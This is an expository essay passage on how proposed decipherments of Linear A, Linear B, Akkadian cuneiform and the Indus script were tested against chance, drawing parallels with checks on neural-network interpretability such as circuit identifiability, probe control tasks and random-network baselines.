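She adds that a Semitic language would need more text too. Semitic languages put the core of a word in its consonants and much of the grammar in its vowels, while each Linear A sign combines a consonant and a vowel. In Arabic, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kutiba* means "it was written". A scribe using a script like Linear A would write them as ka-ta-ba and ku-ti-ba, which share only one sign, so a decipherer could easily miss that they are forms of the same verb.

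Barber says that below the threshold one can neither prove nor disprove a decipherment. Her claim about disproof seems a little too strong, since a reading that put the word for "wine" next to a picture of wheat would be doubtful. But she is right that a sensible-looking translation is weak evidence when there is so little text. Her main example is the Phaistos Disc, a single stamped clay disc from Crete that people have "deciphered" many times, once as a double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur.

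### A Semitic reading of Linear A

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of his, describes his argument. Di Mino started with a prayer formula that recurs at five Minoan sanctuaries. At one of them its first word is A-TA-I-*301-WA-JA, where J is pronounced "y" and *301 is a sign with no accepted value. He read this sign as "na", which gave him "nawaya", and connected that with the Semitic root n-w-y, "to dwell". He then proposed values for 40 signs, 13 of them previously unknown, and compiled a lexicon of 408 words.

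The opening step is weak because Di Mino was free to choose the first consonant. WA and JA supply the w and the y, but the n comes from the sign whose value he was choosing, so any root ending in w-y would have given him a word. Hebrew also has q-w-y, "to hope", and ṣ-w-y, "to command", and either would suit a prayer.

Choosing a sign's value from about 60 syllables uses log₂ 60, or 5.9, bits of freedom. If one in four random triples of consonants matched some Semitic root (an invented figure), each match would provide 2 bits of evidence, so the new value would need good matches in at least three unrelated words to offset that freedom. The five sanctuaries don't count as five matches, because they have versions of the same word. Some of the 408 words may well supply the missing support, but only if Di Mino fixed the sign's value first and did not adjust the words' meanings to fit.

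AI had a smaller part in this than the headlines suggested. Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write scripts that organised and searched the corpus, but the Semitic idea was his own. Adkins (2026) argues in *Cracking the code* that every successful decipherment needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither. In the corrected version of the article in Stuff, she says that AI can check a hunch against a whole archive in minutes, but also that almost any hypothesis will find scattered matches in so small a corpus. Someone who tries a thousand hunches and keeps the best one therefore gains another 10 bits of freedom, and readers who see only that hunch can't allow for the other 999.

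Cyrus Gordon published a version of the Semitic theory in 1957, but it never won wide acceptance. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?*, by one of his students, attributes this largely to a prejudice that Semitic peoples were not seafarers. *Writing in Bronze Age Crete* (Salgarella, 2025) still described Linear A as undeciphered. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing Di Mino's work in June 2026, according to AI Clambake, but no specialist appears to have published a verdict.

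### A Sanskrit reading of the Indus signs

Bharath Rao, a cryptographer in the United States who writes as Yajnadevam, uses Shannon's theory to help justify his decipherment of the Indus script. According to ThePrint's *Here are two Indians who've tried to crack the Indus script*, he treats the whole Indus corpus as one large cryptogram. He searches for Sanskrit words that fit the patterns of repeated signs, then keeps only the sign values that work across inscriptions. He concludes that 76 "allographs", or variant forms of letters, make up most of the signs and that combined signs make up the rest. He says he can read every inscription as grammatical post-Vedic Sanskrit and has translated more than 500.

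A simple calculation supports the appeal to Shannon. Suppose each of the 417 signs in the standard catalogue can stand for any of about 50 Sanskrit letters. The key then has 417 × log₂ 50, or about 2,350 bits. At 2 bits of redundancy per sign, roughly 1,200 signs would be enough to determine the key. The corpus that Rao, Yadav and colleagues (a different Rao) analysed in 2009 has about 7,000 signs.

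But the 2 bits are a guess, and the true figure is probably much lower. Redundancy builds up over a run of letters because each letter limits what the next is likely to be. In Shannon's shift-cipher example, the third letter removed about twice as much uncertainty as the first, and his estimate for English relied on patterns extending over about eight letters. Indus inscriptions average fewer than five signs, so 1,500 of these short texts constrain the key much less than a continuous text of the same total length would.

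The redundancy also depends on what the decipherer accepts as Sanskrit. If only one in 32 random strings of five letters would pass, each five-sign inscription supplies 5 bits, or one bit per sign, and the key requires about 2,350 signs. If half of them would pass, each sign supplies only 0.2 bits and the key requires nearly 12,000 signs, more than the corpus contains. These pass rates are invented, but anyone with Yajnadevam's rules could measure the real one. Until someone does, the ability to read every inscription is as much a reason to doubt the decipherment as to trust it.

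Other assumptions are doubtful too. Specialists disagree about which marks are different letters and which are one letter in different handwriting, and ThePrint gives sign counts of 386, 417 and 694. Every decision to merge two signs is another free choice. Sanskrit is also a doubtful choice of language. The seals date from the third millennium BC, while the usual view, which Yajnadevam rejects, is that Sanskrit reached the region in the middle of the second, and post-Vedic Sanskrit is later still.

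Yajnadevam's paper has not been peer reviewed, and detailed published criticism of it seems scarce. The main challenge comes from incompatible proposals. Bahata Ansumali Mukhopadhyay, a software engineer who has published on the signs in peer-reviewed journals, argues that they stand for whole words and ideas rather than spelling out sounds, and that the seals worked rather like revenue stamps. Others have proposed Dravidian languages, including Tamil in a 2026 preprint. Even a perfect argument that only one Sanskrit reading fits would not rule out these alternatives, because it assumes the language is Sanskrit.

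### Rival explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data are compatible with only one setting of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether the usual interpretability tests rule out all but one explanation of a given behaviour in a given network.

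The networks were small enough to search by brute force. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. An explanation has to state which logical steps the network performs and which neurons carry out each one. For instance, one neuron might compute "A or B", another "A and B", and the output might be 1 when the first is on and the second is off.

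Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways. The first is to find a circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and then label its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each allowed 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons with logical operations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its steps. To test a match, the researcher records a neuron's activation on one input, substitutes it while the network processes another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed the test perfectly, and they found a total of 159 different ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons.

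An example from a similar network in the paper's appendix helps explain the large numbers. One neuron computes NAND (off only when both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (on only when both are 0). A later neuron receives both signals, and the labels "NAND or NOR" and "copy of NAND" fit it equally well. The labels disagree only when NAND is off and NOR is on, and no input produces that combination.

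More data can't settle which label fits, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the researchers had already used them all. But an experimenter can create the missing combination of activations by taking one from each of two different runs, and then see which label still fits.

The explanations disagree somewhat less than the totals suggest. Two of the algorithms that passed in the appendix, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", are logically equivalent, and they fit the same pairs of neurons with some of the on and off labels swapped. Most people would call them one explanation in two notations. Other differences are real, however. Two separate neurons in this network can each serve as "A or B", so an explanation that names only one doesn't show whether the network depends on the other.

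As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm method. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the algorithm method. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four operations. This is roughly what one would expect from Shannon's formula, because extra neurons give the interpreter more freedom, as a bigger key does, and extra tasks add constraints, as more text does.

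These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in much bigger models, but argue that someone would have to show why. That seems fair, because a language model has far more behaviour to constrain an explanation but also far more parts to build one from, and the toy results don't show which would matter more.

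### Narrowing the field

Another way to narrow the choice is to prefer the simplest circuit, the one with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. They are more hopeful about stricter causal tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify every part it leaves out. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

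Williams and colleagues would instead judge each explanation by its usefulness, without requiring a unique one. Physicists already use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions.

We can accept several rival explanations as long as they agree about the cases we care about. But explanations that place the same step in different neurons can disagree about what happens when someone deletes one of those neurons. An engineer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model has to know whether a second neuron can still produce it after the first is deleted.

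## How did past decipherers show that their readings were right?

Michael Ventris, the English architect who deciphered Linear B in 1952, thought that a decipherment needed a final check, preferably on "virgin material". He wanted to rule out "fantasy, coincidence or circular reasoning", as quoted in *Silent letters from the past* (Robinson, 2002). Statisticians call such material held-out data because it played no part in forming the interpretation. Within a year, a clay tablet about pots provided the check. A century earlier, four decipherers of Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia, had tested their readings differently, by translating the same inscription without seeing each other's work.

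### Sorting the signs before reading them

Linear B survives on clay tablets from Knossos in Crete, where Arthur Evans began digging in 1900, and from sites on the Greek mainland. It has about 87 signs for sounds. That is too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. The tablets also have numerals and small drawings of people, horses, chariots and pots. Scholars could tell that the tablets were palace accounts long before they could read them.

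In the 1940s Alice Kober, a classicist in Brooklyn, noticed groups of words that began alike but ended differently, and argued that the endings were grammatical. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains what follows from this using the Italian word for "good", which is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. A syllabic script would spell these bu-o-no and bu-o-na. Someone who couldn't read either word could still guess that the two final signs share a consonant and have different vowels. Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* describes how Kober used such guesses to arrange signs in a grid, with one row for each consonant and one column for each vowel, though she didn't know what any of the consonants or vowels were.

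Ventris extended the grid after 1951, when Emmett Bennett published the tablets from Pylos, on the mainland, with a reliable list of signs. He added evidence from spelling. If scribes wrote the same name in two ways that differed by one sign, the two signs probably sounded similar. By February 1952 he had placed 48 signs, and only seven were wrong, according to Nash, in *Cracking the Code of Linear B*. This is a small part of the grid, using the numbers by which scholars refer to the signs:

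| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant A | 73 | 15 |
| Consonant B | 30 | 52 |
| Consonant C | 41 | 12 |

### From a harbour to a language

Ventris still had to assign sounds to the signs. He guessed that sign 08 was "a", because it was very common at the beginning of words and rare elsewhere. Signs for bare vowels show this pattern in a syllabic script, since most vowels inside a word follow a consonant. Two other signs looked like the signs for "na" and "ti" in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. Their places in the grid suggested that consonant B was n and vowel 1 was i, so sign 30 should be "ni".

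He then looked for place names, which often outlive the language that produced them. The harbour of Knossos was called Amnisos, which a syllabic script would have to spell something like a-mi-ni-so. Only one suitable word on the tablets, 08-73-30-12, had "a" first and "ni" third. That made 73 "mi" and 12 "so". Sign 73 was already in the column for the vowel i, as this reading required.

Ventris could now read more values from the grid without any new guesses. Sign 15 was "mo", 52 was "no" and 41 was "si". Another common word, 70-52-12, ended in "no-so", and according to the grid, sign 70 had the vowel o. Ventris took the word to be ko-no-so, Knossos, which made sign 70 "ko".

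So far nothing pointed to Greek, because people speaking any language might have used these place names. But scholars had identified the words for "boy" and "girl" from lists of women and their children, and both words began with "ko". They fitted *korwos* and *korwa*, the early Greek forms, if the scribes had left out the r. The words before totals read to-so and to-sa, close to the Greek for "so much".

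Ventris had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, and he called the Greek idea "a frivolous digression". This makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for his Greek readings, though he had to accept some odd spelling rules to make Greek fit. The scribes apparently used the same signs for l and r, and dropped s, n and r at the ends of words. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) gives the fullest account of these steps. John Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist and wartime codebreaker, heard Ventris announce the result on BBC radio in July 1952. He tested Ventris's sign values for four days, found 23 plausible Greek words and became his collaborator.

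### The tripod tablet

That summer the American archaeologist Carl Blegen dug up about 400 more tablets at Pylos. Ventris wrote beforehand that these ought to clearly confirm his values if he was right, and he sent Blegen a list of them. Nobody could read the new tablets yet, because a hard layer of lime covered them. After conservators cleaned them over the winter, Blegen tried the values on a tablet (now known as PY Ta 641) that listed pots.

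| Signs, read with Ventris's values | Greek meaning | Drawing and numeral |
|---|---|---|
| ti-ri-po-de | two tripods | Three-legged cauldron, 2 |
| ti-ri-po | tripod | Three-legged cauldron, 1 |
| qe-to-ro-we | four-eared | Pot with four handles, 1 (in two entries) |
| ti-ri-o-we-e | three-eared (two of them) | Pot with three handles, 2 |
| ti-ri-jo-we | three-eared | Pot with three handles, 1 |
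| a-no-we | without ears | Pot with no handles, 1 |
| qe-to | No agreed reading | Narrow-necked jar, 3 |

Greeks called the handles of a pot its ears. Early Greek also had a dual, a special form for exactly two of something, and the extra "-de" in the first row is its ending. Blegen asked Ventris whether coincidence could be ruled out.

The word for "four" begins with the sign "qe", unlike the classical Greek *tettares*, but linguists had already worked out that an older form began with a "kw" sound, like the Latin *quattuor*. The same sign had worried Ventris earlier. He had concluded from its position at the ends of words that it meant "and", which is *te* in classical Greek. The older form of that word also began with "kw", like the Latin *-que*. So both readings looked wrong but were what a Greek text of this age should contain.

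Some of the tablet doesn't fit the decipherment. Besides the unexplained jar, one entry has an adjective in the dual next to the numeral 1. Chadwick attributes this to the scribe thinking ahead to the next entry, which lists two pots. That is plausible, but it was proposed after the mismatch was found, and a decipherment that needed many such explanations would be hard to trust.

### How likely was this by chance?

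Chadwick called the odds against an accidental match "astronomical" but didn't calculate them. A calculation has to avoid counting the same match twice. A scribe writing in any language would probably use the same word for both four-handled pots, so the second pot isn't a separate match. The second use of "ti-ri" isn't one either, since many languages would have the same "three" in "three-legged" and "three-handled". This leaves three separate matches, the words for "tripod", "four" and "without".

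Suppose Ventris's values were wrong and turned each word into a random string of syllables. He and Chadwick published 65 values, which can form 65³, or about 275,000, three-syllable strings. If a generous reader would accept 100 of these as Greek for a three-legged pot and another 100 as Greek for "four", the chance of each match is about 1 in 2,750. The values can also form 4,225 two-syllable strings. If the reader would accept 40 of these as the beginning of "without ears", the chance of that match is about 1 in 106.

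Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 1 in 800 million. But Blegen had some 400 tablets and picked out a striking one, so allowing for 400 attempts raises the chance to about 1 in 2 million.

The acceptance figures are invented, and if Ventris's values were wrong, they still wouldn't be random, because he had chosen them to produce Greek words on other tablets. If the reader accepts ten times as many strings for each of the three words, so that 1,000 would pass as "tripod", the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, which is small but not astronomically small. To be accepted, each word had to suit the drawing beside it as well as sound Greek.

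This famous test directly covers only a fifth of the sign values that Ventris and Chadwick had published, because the matching words in the table contain just 13 different signs. The tablet supports the other values only indirectly, through the grid and through words in which those signs appear alongside the 13.

### Was it a fair test?

Some critics suggested that Ventris had already known the tablet's contents and had based his sign values on them. Blegen replied that its fragments were excavated during the weeks when Ventris was writing his first note on Greek, and that nobody could have read them before they were cleaned. Someone then proposed, without evidence, that Ventris had found a similar tablet, used it and destroyed it. We know of these exchanges mainly from Chadwick, who was defending his own work, but the dates of the excavation and the cleaning don't depend on his opinion of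 the critics.

Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, raised a better objection to the earlier readings. He pointed out that readers couldn't tell which words Ventris had used to fix the signs' values. Any word he had used this way was no evidence for those values. The same is true of Di Mino's "nawaya" in Linear A.

Chadwick answered that each value also has to work in other words. He used an English cipher with six words: XYZ, ZYX, XY, ZY, XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, they read GOD, DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD. If X and Z are swapped, the first four still read as words: DOG, GOD, DO and GO. The mistake shows only in the last two, which become DOOG and OGG. The example supports Chadwick, but it also shows why Beattie was right to ask. The first four words alone would have been poor evidence, because errors can cancel out, as Davidson's did with "Rome".

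Other objections concerned the spelling rules, which allowed a single sign such as "ka" to represent up to 70 syllables, including "ga", "kha", "kas" and "kan". A three-sign word could then in theory have 70³, or 343,000, readings. Chadwick replied that many of these combinations are impossible, since one choice often rules out another, and that the result must also be a real word that fits its context.

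Loose rules had let earlier decipherers go badly wrong. The Bulgarian scholar Vladimir Georgiev thought the language of Linear B was largely Greek, and he treated whatever didn't fit Greek as pre-Greek. He read one phrase from Knossos as "to the great grandmother-eagle". With Ventris's sign values it means "in the month of Karaerios", and the two readings share no sign values. Georgiev later accepted Ventris's decipherment.

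Under Ventris's rules, a string of signs can have many Greek readings, but a given Greek word usually has only one or two possible spellings. *Tripos* has to be written ti-ri-po, because every consonant needs a vowel and the final s is dropped. A reader who sees a drawing of a tripod can therefore predict the signs beside it fairly precisely. Where there is no drawing or other context, as with most personal names, the number of possible readings remains a serious problem.

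Ernst Grumach, a German scholar, asked whether the rules just made foreign words look Greek. The best reply is that Greek words, with Greek grammatical endings, kept appearing beside the right drawings. Another case was found in 1955 in the museum at Iraklion in Crete, whose director, Nikolaos Platon, had thought the decipherment unproven. Evans had found a tablet with drawings of horses' heads, some without manes. He noticed that the word beside the maneless heads might be po-lo, like the Greek *pōlos*, "foal", but he rejected this reading because he was sure that the language wasn't Greek.

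Chadwick found the missing left-hand end of that tablet in a tray of weathered fragments, and it fitted the piece on display. The new words read i-qo and o-no, which correspond to the Greek for "horse" and "ass". Critics objected that the asses drawn on the tablet looked just like the horses. That weakens the second match but not the first, and Platon gradually changed his mind.

Even Saul Levin, a severe critic, accepted part of the decipherment. In 1964 he devised a very strict test of each sign's value. About half the signs passed, and the rest failed for lack of evidence. He still suspected that some of the tablets' words belonged to another language.

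### What nobody can read yet

Linear B has since become a test case for decipherment programs because most of its signs have known values. Ventris had values for only about two-thirds of the signs when he spoke on the radio. Almost seventy years later, Judson counts nearly one-sixth as undeciphered, which would be about 14 signs. Many of these occur too rarely for anyone to check a proposed value.

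Ernst Risch, a linguist in Zurich, noticed that a rare pair of marks, which others had read as "wo-wo", consisted of one sign and its mirror image. He suggested that the pair was a single sign, "dwo", which would spell the Greek for "two". A tablet that came to light later had this sign next to the numeral 2.

Knowing the sounds doesn't always make a text clear. Chadwick estimated that about three-quarters of the complete words on the Linear B tablets are names, and many of these fit several Greek names or none. One fully translated tablet records 14 women at Pylos, slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold", but nobody knows what the gold was for or why it involved the women.

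### Four translations under seal

By the 1850s Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British officer and diplomat, said they could read Akkadian, which was written in cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped marks. They had help from inscriptions that repeated the same text in Old Persian, Elamite and Babylonian, a form of Akkadian. Hincks and Rawlinson maintained that one sign could stand for several syllables. *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (Torres Torres, 2007) describes how sceptical scholars doubted that even the Assyrians could have read such a script. If the decipherers could pick whichever syllable suited them, they might be making up the translations.

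William Henry Fox Talbot proposed a test. In March 1857 he sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of an inscription of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I, who reigned around 1100 BC. Rawlinson was about to publish his own translation, and Talbot explained that if his came out afterwards and agreed with it, doubters would attribute the agreement to Rawlinson's authority.

The society also asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar working in France, for sealed translations. Rawlinson translated the whole inscription, which has 54 paragraphs, and Talbot translated most of it. Hincks had time for only 28 paragraphs. Oppert translated all or part of 21, working from a poorer copy and writing in English, which was not his usual language.

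Talbot, Hincks and colleagues, in *Comparative Translations*, printed the versions side by side, together with the examiners' reports. The examiners included the historian George Grote and the Egyptologist Gardner Wilkinson. They read the versions passage by passage and compared both the general sense and the meanings of particular words. Horace Hayman Wilson, the society's president, later went through them paragraph by paragraph. These are some of the results:

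| | Rawlinson | Hincks | Talbot | Oppert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy force | 20,000 men, five kings | 20,000 men, five kings | 20,000 men, five kings | 20,000 men, five kings |
| What the number 50 counts | Years | Years | Years | Tribes |
| Part of the booty | 180 iron vessels | 180 loads of wood | 180 "shinki" of treasure | Not translated |
| Animals the king hunted | Wild buffaloes | Wild elephants | "Amsi" (left in Akkadian) | Not translated |
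| The storm god | Vul | Iv | Yem | Ao |

The translators nearly always agreed about what happened, such as who fought whom, which temple the king repaired and whom he cursed. They were less reliable on individual nouns. Their agreement on numbers is less impressive than it looks because, as Wilkinson pointed out, the scribes wrote numbers with special signs instead of spelling them out. Someone who knows no Finnish can likewise recognize the number 180 in a Finnish newspaper.

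In a few places the versions had almost nothing in common. Wilson described Hincks's and Rawlinson's versions of one paragraph, which Rawlinson had marked as very difficult, as totally different. The translators often flagged such passages or left them blank. Rawlinson and Hincks, who had studied the script longest, agreed most closely, as one would expect if they were learning a real language and not inventing one.

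### What agreement can't rule out

The best evidence that the translators had not invented their readings was a list of 39 countries in the versions by Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert. Wilson thought that at most three of the names really differed across the three versions. If each sign had two equally good readings and the translators had chosen freely, two of them would have agreed on a four-sign name only one time in 16. They must have been following rules that left them little choice, which the sceptics had doubted.

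But the translators could have agreed on the wrong rules. Wilson noted that they agreed partly because they used sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed. If those two had swapped the values of two signs, everyone who relied on them would have produced the same wrong names. Translators who had learnt a wrong word meaning from one another would also have agreed. Similarly, separately trained SAEs may agree partly because they all favour descriptions with few active features.

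Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, a modern edition of the inscription, calls the storm god Adad, so all four translators had his name wrong. The examiners could see there was an error because the four names differed. If the others had followed Rawlinson and written "Vul", the examiners would have counted a shared mistake as an agreement.

In a joint report, Grote and the dean of St Paul's called the coincidences "very remarkable" but declined to judge how the decipherers had found the sign values. Wilson went further and considered the values almost definitively established, though he thought the meanings of many words were still uncertain. According to Torres Torres, the society officially recognised the decipherment because of the test.

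Recognition was reasonable because the values had support beyond the translators' agreement. The examiners also noticed that many of the peoples and gods in the translations had names like those in the Bible and other ancient sources. Comparing names with outside sources can expose a mistake that all the translators share. The drawings on the tripod tablet provided the same kind of check for Ventris and Chadwick, who were using the same grid and would have agreed even if it had been wrong.

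## Would the same method have found a meaning in anything?

The tripod tablet was a good test of Ventris's decipherment of Linear B because its drawings could have contradicted his readings. Where there are no drawings, investigators can still test the method by running it on material that can't contain the claimed meaning, such as a scrambled text, a language the writers never spoke or an untrained network. If the method finds a meaning there too, its success on the real material is weak evidence.

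### A Tamil reading of the Indus seals

On 24 November 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced on X that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions. He told National Geographic that they began by asking Claude to decipher the script. Claude answered that this was impossible without something like the Rosetta Stone, and Raj asked how people had deciphered Linear B.

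Raj and his collaborator assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals give names and titles. They think each seal has an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, translated the picture into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and then assessed which language's personal names fitted the seals best. Old Tamil fitted best, and the preprint claims to have deciphered 150 signs, 86 per cent of the legible ones.

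The resemblance to the decipherment of Linear B is fairly loose. Ventris built his grid before he gave most signs a sound, and he rarely relied on what they looked like. A sign's appearance can mislead. The capital letter A, for example, began as a drawing of an ox's head. Claude's training data also probably included many earlier proposals that the script records a language in the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil. Claude may therefore have tended to see pictures in the signs that fit a Tamil reading.

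As a control, Raj and his collaborator scrambled the signs on the seals and tried each language again. They reasoned that if they could read nothing in the scrambled seals, the pattern in the real ones was genuine.

Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that someone could game the method by choosing "picture-friendly" names. He ran the same code with Japanese, and it produced a Japanese reading of the same seal. Japanese suited the test because many of its surnames combine words for things that are easy to draw, such as Ishikawa ("stone river") and Yamada ("mountain rice field"). Garlapati concluded that nobody had deciphered the script.

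### Why scrambling the seals was not enough

Suppose the method could read the following percentages of the seals (all the figures are invented):

| | Real seals | Scrambled seals |
|---|---|---|
| Old Tamil | 64 | 20 |
| Sanskrit | 45 | 15 |
| Japanese | 62 | 19 |

Comparing the two columns tests whether the order of the signs matters. The null model is that each seal has the same signs in random order, and a fall from 64 to 20 would be good evidence against it. But a date or a Japanese name also stops making sense when its parts are shuffled, so the fall wouldn't be evidence for Tamil in particular. Like the 2009 entropy score, this control mainly rules out an idea that hardly anyone held.

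Comparing the rows tests whether the language matters. The null model is now that any language with enough suitable names would fit the seals about as well as Tamil. In the invented table, Tamil fits much better than Sanskrit but only slightly better than Japanese, which would leave little reason to think that the seals are in Tamil.

Raj compared three languages, but one of them had to come first even if all three were wrong. Testing a language that the seals could not have been written in would be more useful, because it would show how well a wrong answer can score. Ideally he would test many such languages, with name lists of similar size. If Tamil suited the seals no better than 20 of these languages, it would still come first among the 21 about 5 per cent of the time.

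Garlapati's Japanese reading of one seal shows that the method is permissive, but Tamil could still fit the whole corpus better than Japanese does. Scoring each language on every seal would settle that. Raj doesn't appear to have answered the Japanese test in public. Rajesh Rao, who led the 2009 entropy study, told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods out of hand, but that "we do need rigor and peer review".

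### Readable texts in a script without a language

Another control is to try to read inscriptions that record no language. For *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, Raghavendra (2026) used a program called SIGIL to generate 3,000 seal-like inscriptions for a fictional administration. An inscription might name a god, an official's guild and rank, and the goods he was entitled to. Every text has a meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. The texts average 4.6 signs each and use 419 different signs in total, much like the Indus corpus.

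SIGIL's conditional entropy falls between those of English letters and English words. Other researchers had used a classifier to argue that Pictish symbols were writing, and the same classifier labels SIGIL "writing: syllables". These results support Sproat's objection to the entropy argument, though Raghavendra designed SIGIL with the published statistics in mind.

Raghavendra then tried to decipher SIGIL with a reconstruction of the procedure that Yajnadevam used in *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (2024) to read the Indus signs as Sanskrit. For each of three languages, a program searched for a key that gave each sign a letter and let as many inscriptions as possible split completely into dictionary words.

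| Inscriptions that split into dictionary words | English | Sanskrit | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key fitted to all the texts | 83% | 88% | 68% |
| Key fitted to some texts, then tried on others | 74% | 61% | 44% |
| Random keys (average) | 7% | 6% | 9% |

The middle row is a problem for anyone who relies on held-out data, because a meaningless key turned almost three-quarters of the unseen inscriptions into English words. It probably did so because 51 signs account for 80 per cent of everything written in SIGIL. Once the search has given those signs letters that combine easily, most new inscriptions will be readable too. The tripod tablet was a harder test of Ventris's decipherment, since only Greek words that suited the drawings counted in its favour.

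Comparing a fitted key with random keys is also misleading, because the decipherer searched for his key and nobody searched for the random ones. If his key read 83 per cent of the texts and random keys read only 7 per cent, that would not prove his case. He should compare his key with the best one that an equally long search can find for a different language, or for texts like SIGIL's.

A third check, comparing separately fitted keys, did expose the problem. Raghavendra loosened the rules for Sanskrit, for example by letting a reader add the vowel "a" after a consonant. The fitted key then produced readings for 97 per cent of the texts and 93 per cent of unseen ones. But when the program fitted six keys to resampled versions of the corpus, they agreed on only 9 per cent of the sign values, although each produced readings for more than 93 per cent of the texts. If a script recorded Sanskrit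 and the corpus were large enough, the keys should converge.

This makes Yajnadevam's ability to read every inscription much less impressive. It doesn't prove that the Indus signs aren't writing, and it doesn't directly test Raj's method, which reads signs as words instead of letters.

Sebastian Nehrdich, who works on computer analysis of Sanskrit, ran Yajnadevam's translations through a program that works out the grammatical structure of Sanskrit sentences, and counted how often the result was invalid (quoted in Korn 2025, *Most recent iteration of the same claim*). The error rate was below 10 per cent for genuine Sanskrit texts. For Yajnadevam's translations it was about as high as for German or Icelandic, and higher than for Latin. Nehrdich spent one evening on this and said it wasn't rigorous enough to publish. A fairer comparison would include genuine Sanskrit names and titles as short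 as the Indus inscriptions, since a program made for sentences might fail on those too.

### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond.

The analysis had tested a very large number of small regions separately. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which in this example lowers it from 5 per cent to 0.005 per cent. The researchers had left out any such correction to show what could happen without one.

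*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. Its "dead salmons" are explanations that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The usual example is a network with random weights, which has the same layers and connections as a working model but has not learned anything. The paper lists plausible-looking explanations of such networks from nearly every popular method, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and searches for circuits.

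An early case involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that some maps still looked plausible. A map that traces the outline of a dog can look right to a human viewer even if the network cannot tell dogs from other objects, because the outline is already in the photograph.

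### How a random network can pass a test

Probes are the clearest example of this. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents that property.

A random layer might turn "awful" into (2, −1) and "lovely" into (−1, 3). These numbers are arbitrary, but each word always gets the same ones. A probe trained on enough labelled reviews will therefore learn that a high first number goes with bad reviews. The network only preserves information about which words were present, and the probe learns from the labels which of them indicate a bad review.

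In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "bank" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained a probe to predict the labels. No network could have learned these labels beforehand, so any success must come from the probe memorising them. If a probe scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on arbitrary labels, the first score would be weak evidence about what the network had learned. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

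Training a probe to predict random labels from an unchanged network tests how much the probe can do by itself. Keeping the real labels but randomizing the network's weights removes what the network learned, which tests whether training the network made any difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, then calculates

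p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper reports this test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. At every layer, probes for whether film reviews were positive or negative did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

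The result undermines the inference that a model has learned something because a probe does better than guessing. It doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The later layers began to do better than the random ones, and the probe used only an average of the activations over each text, which may be too crude.

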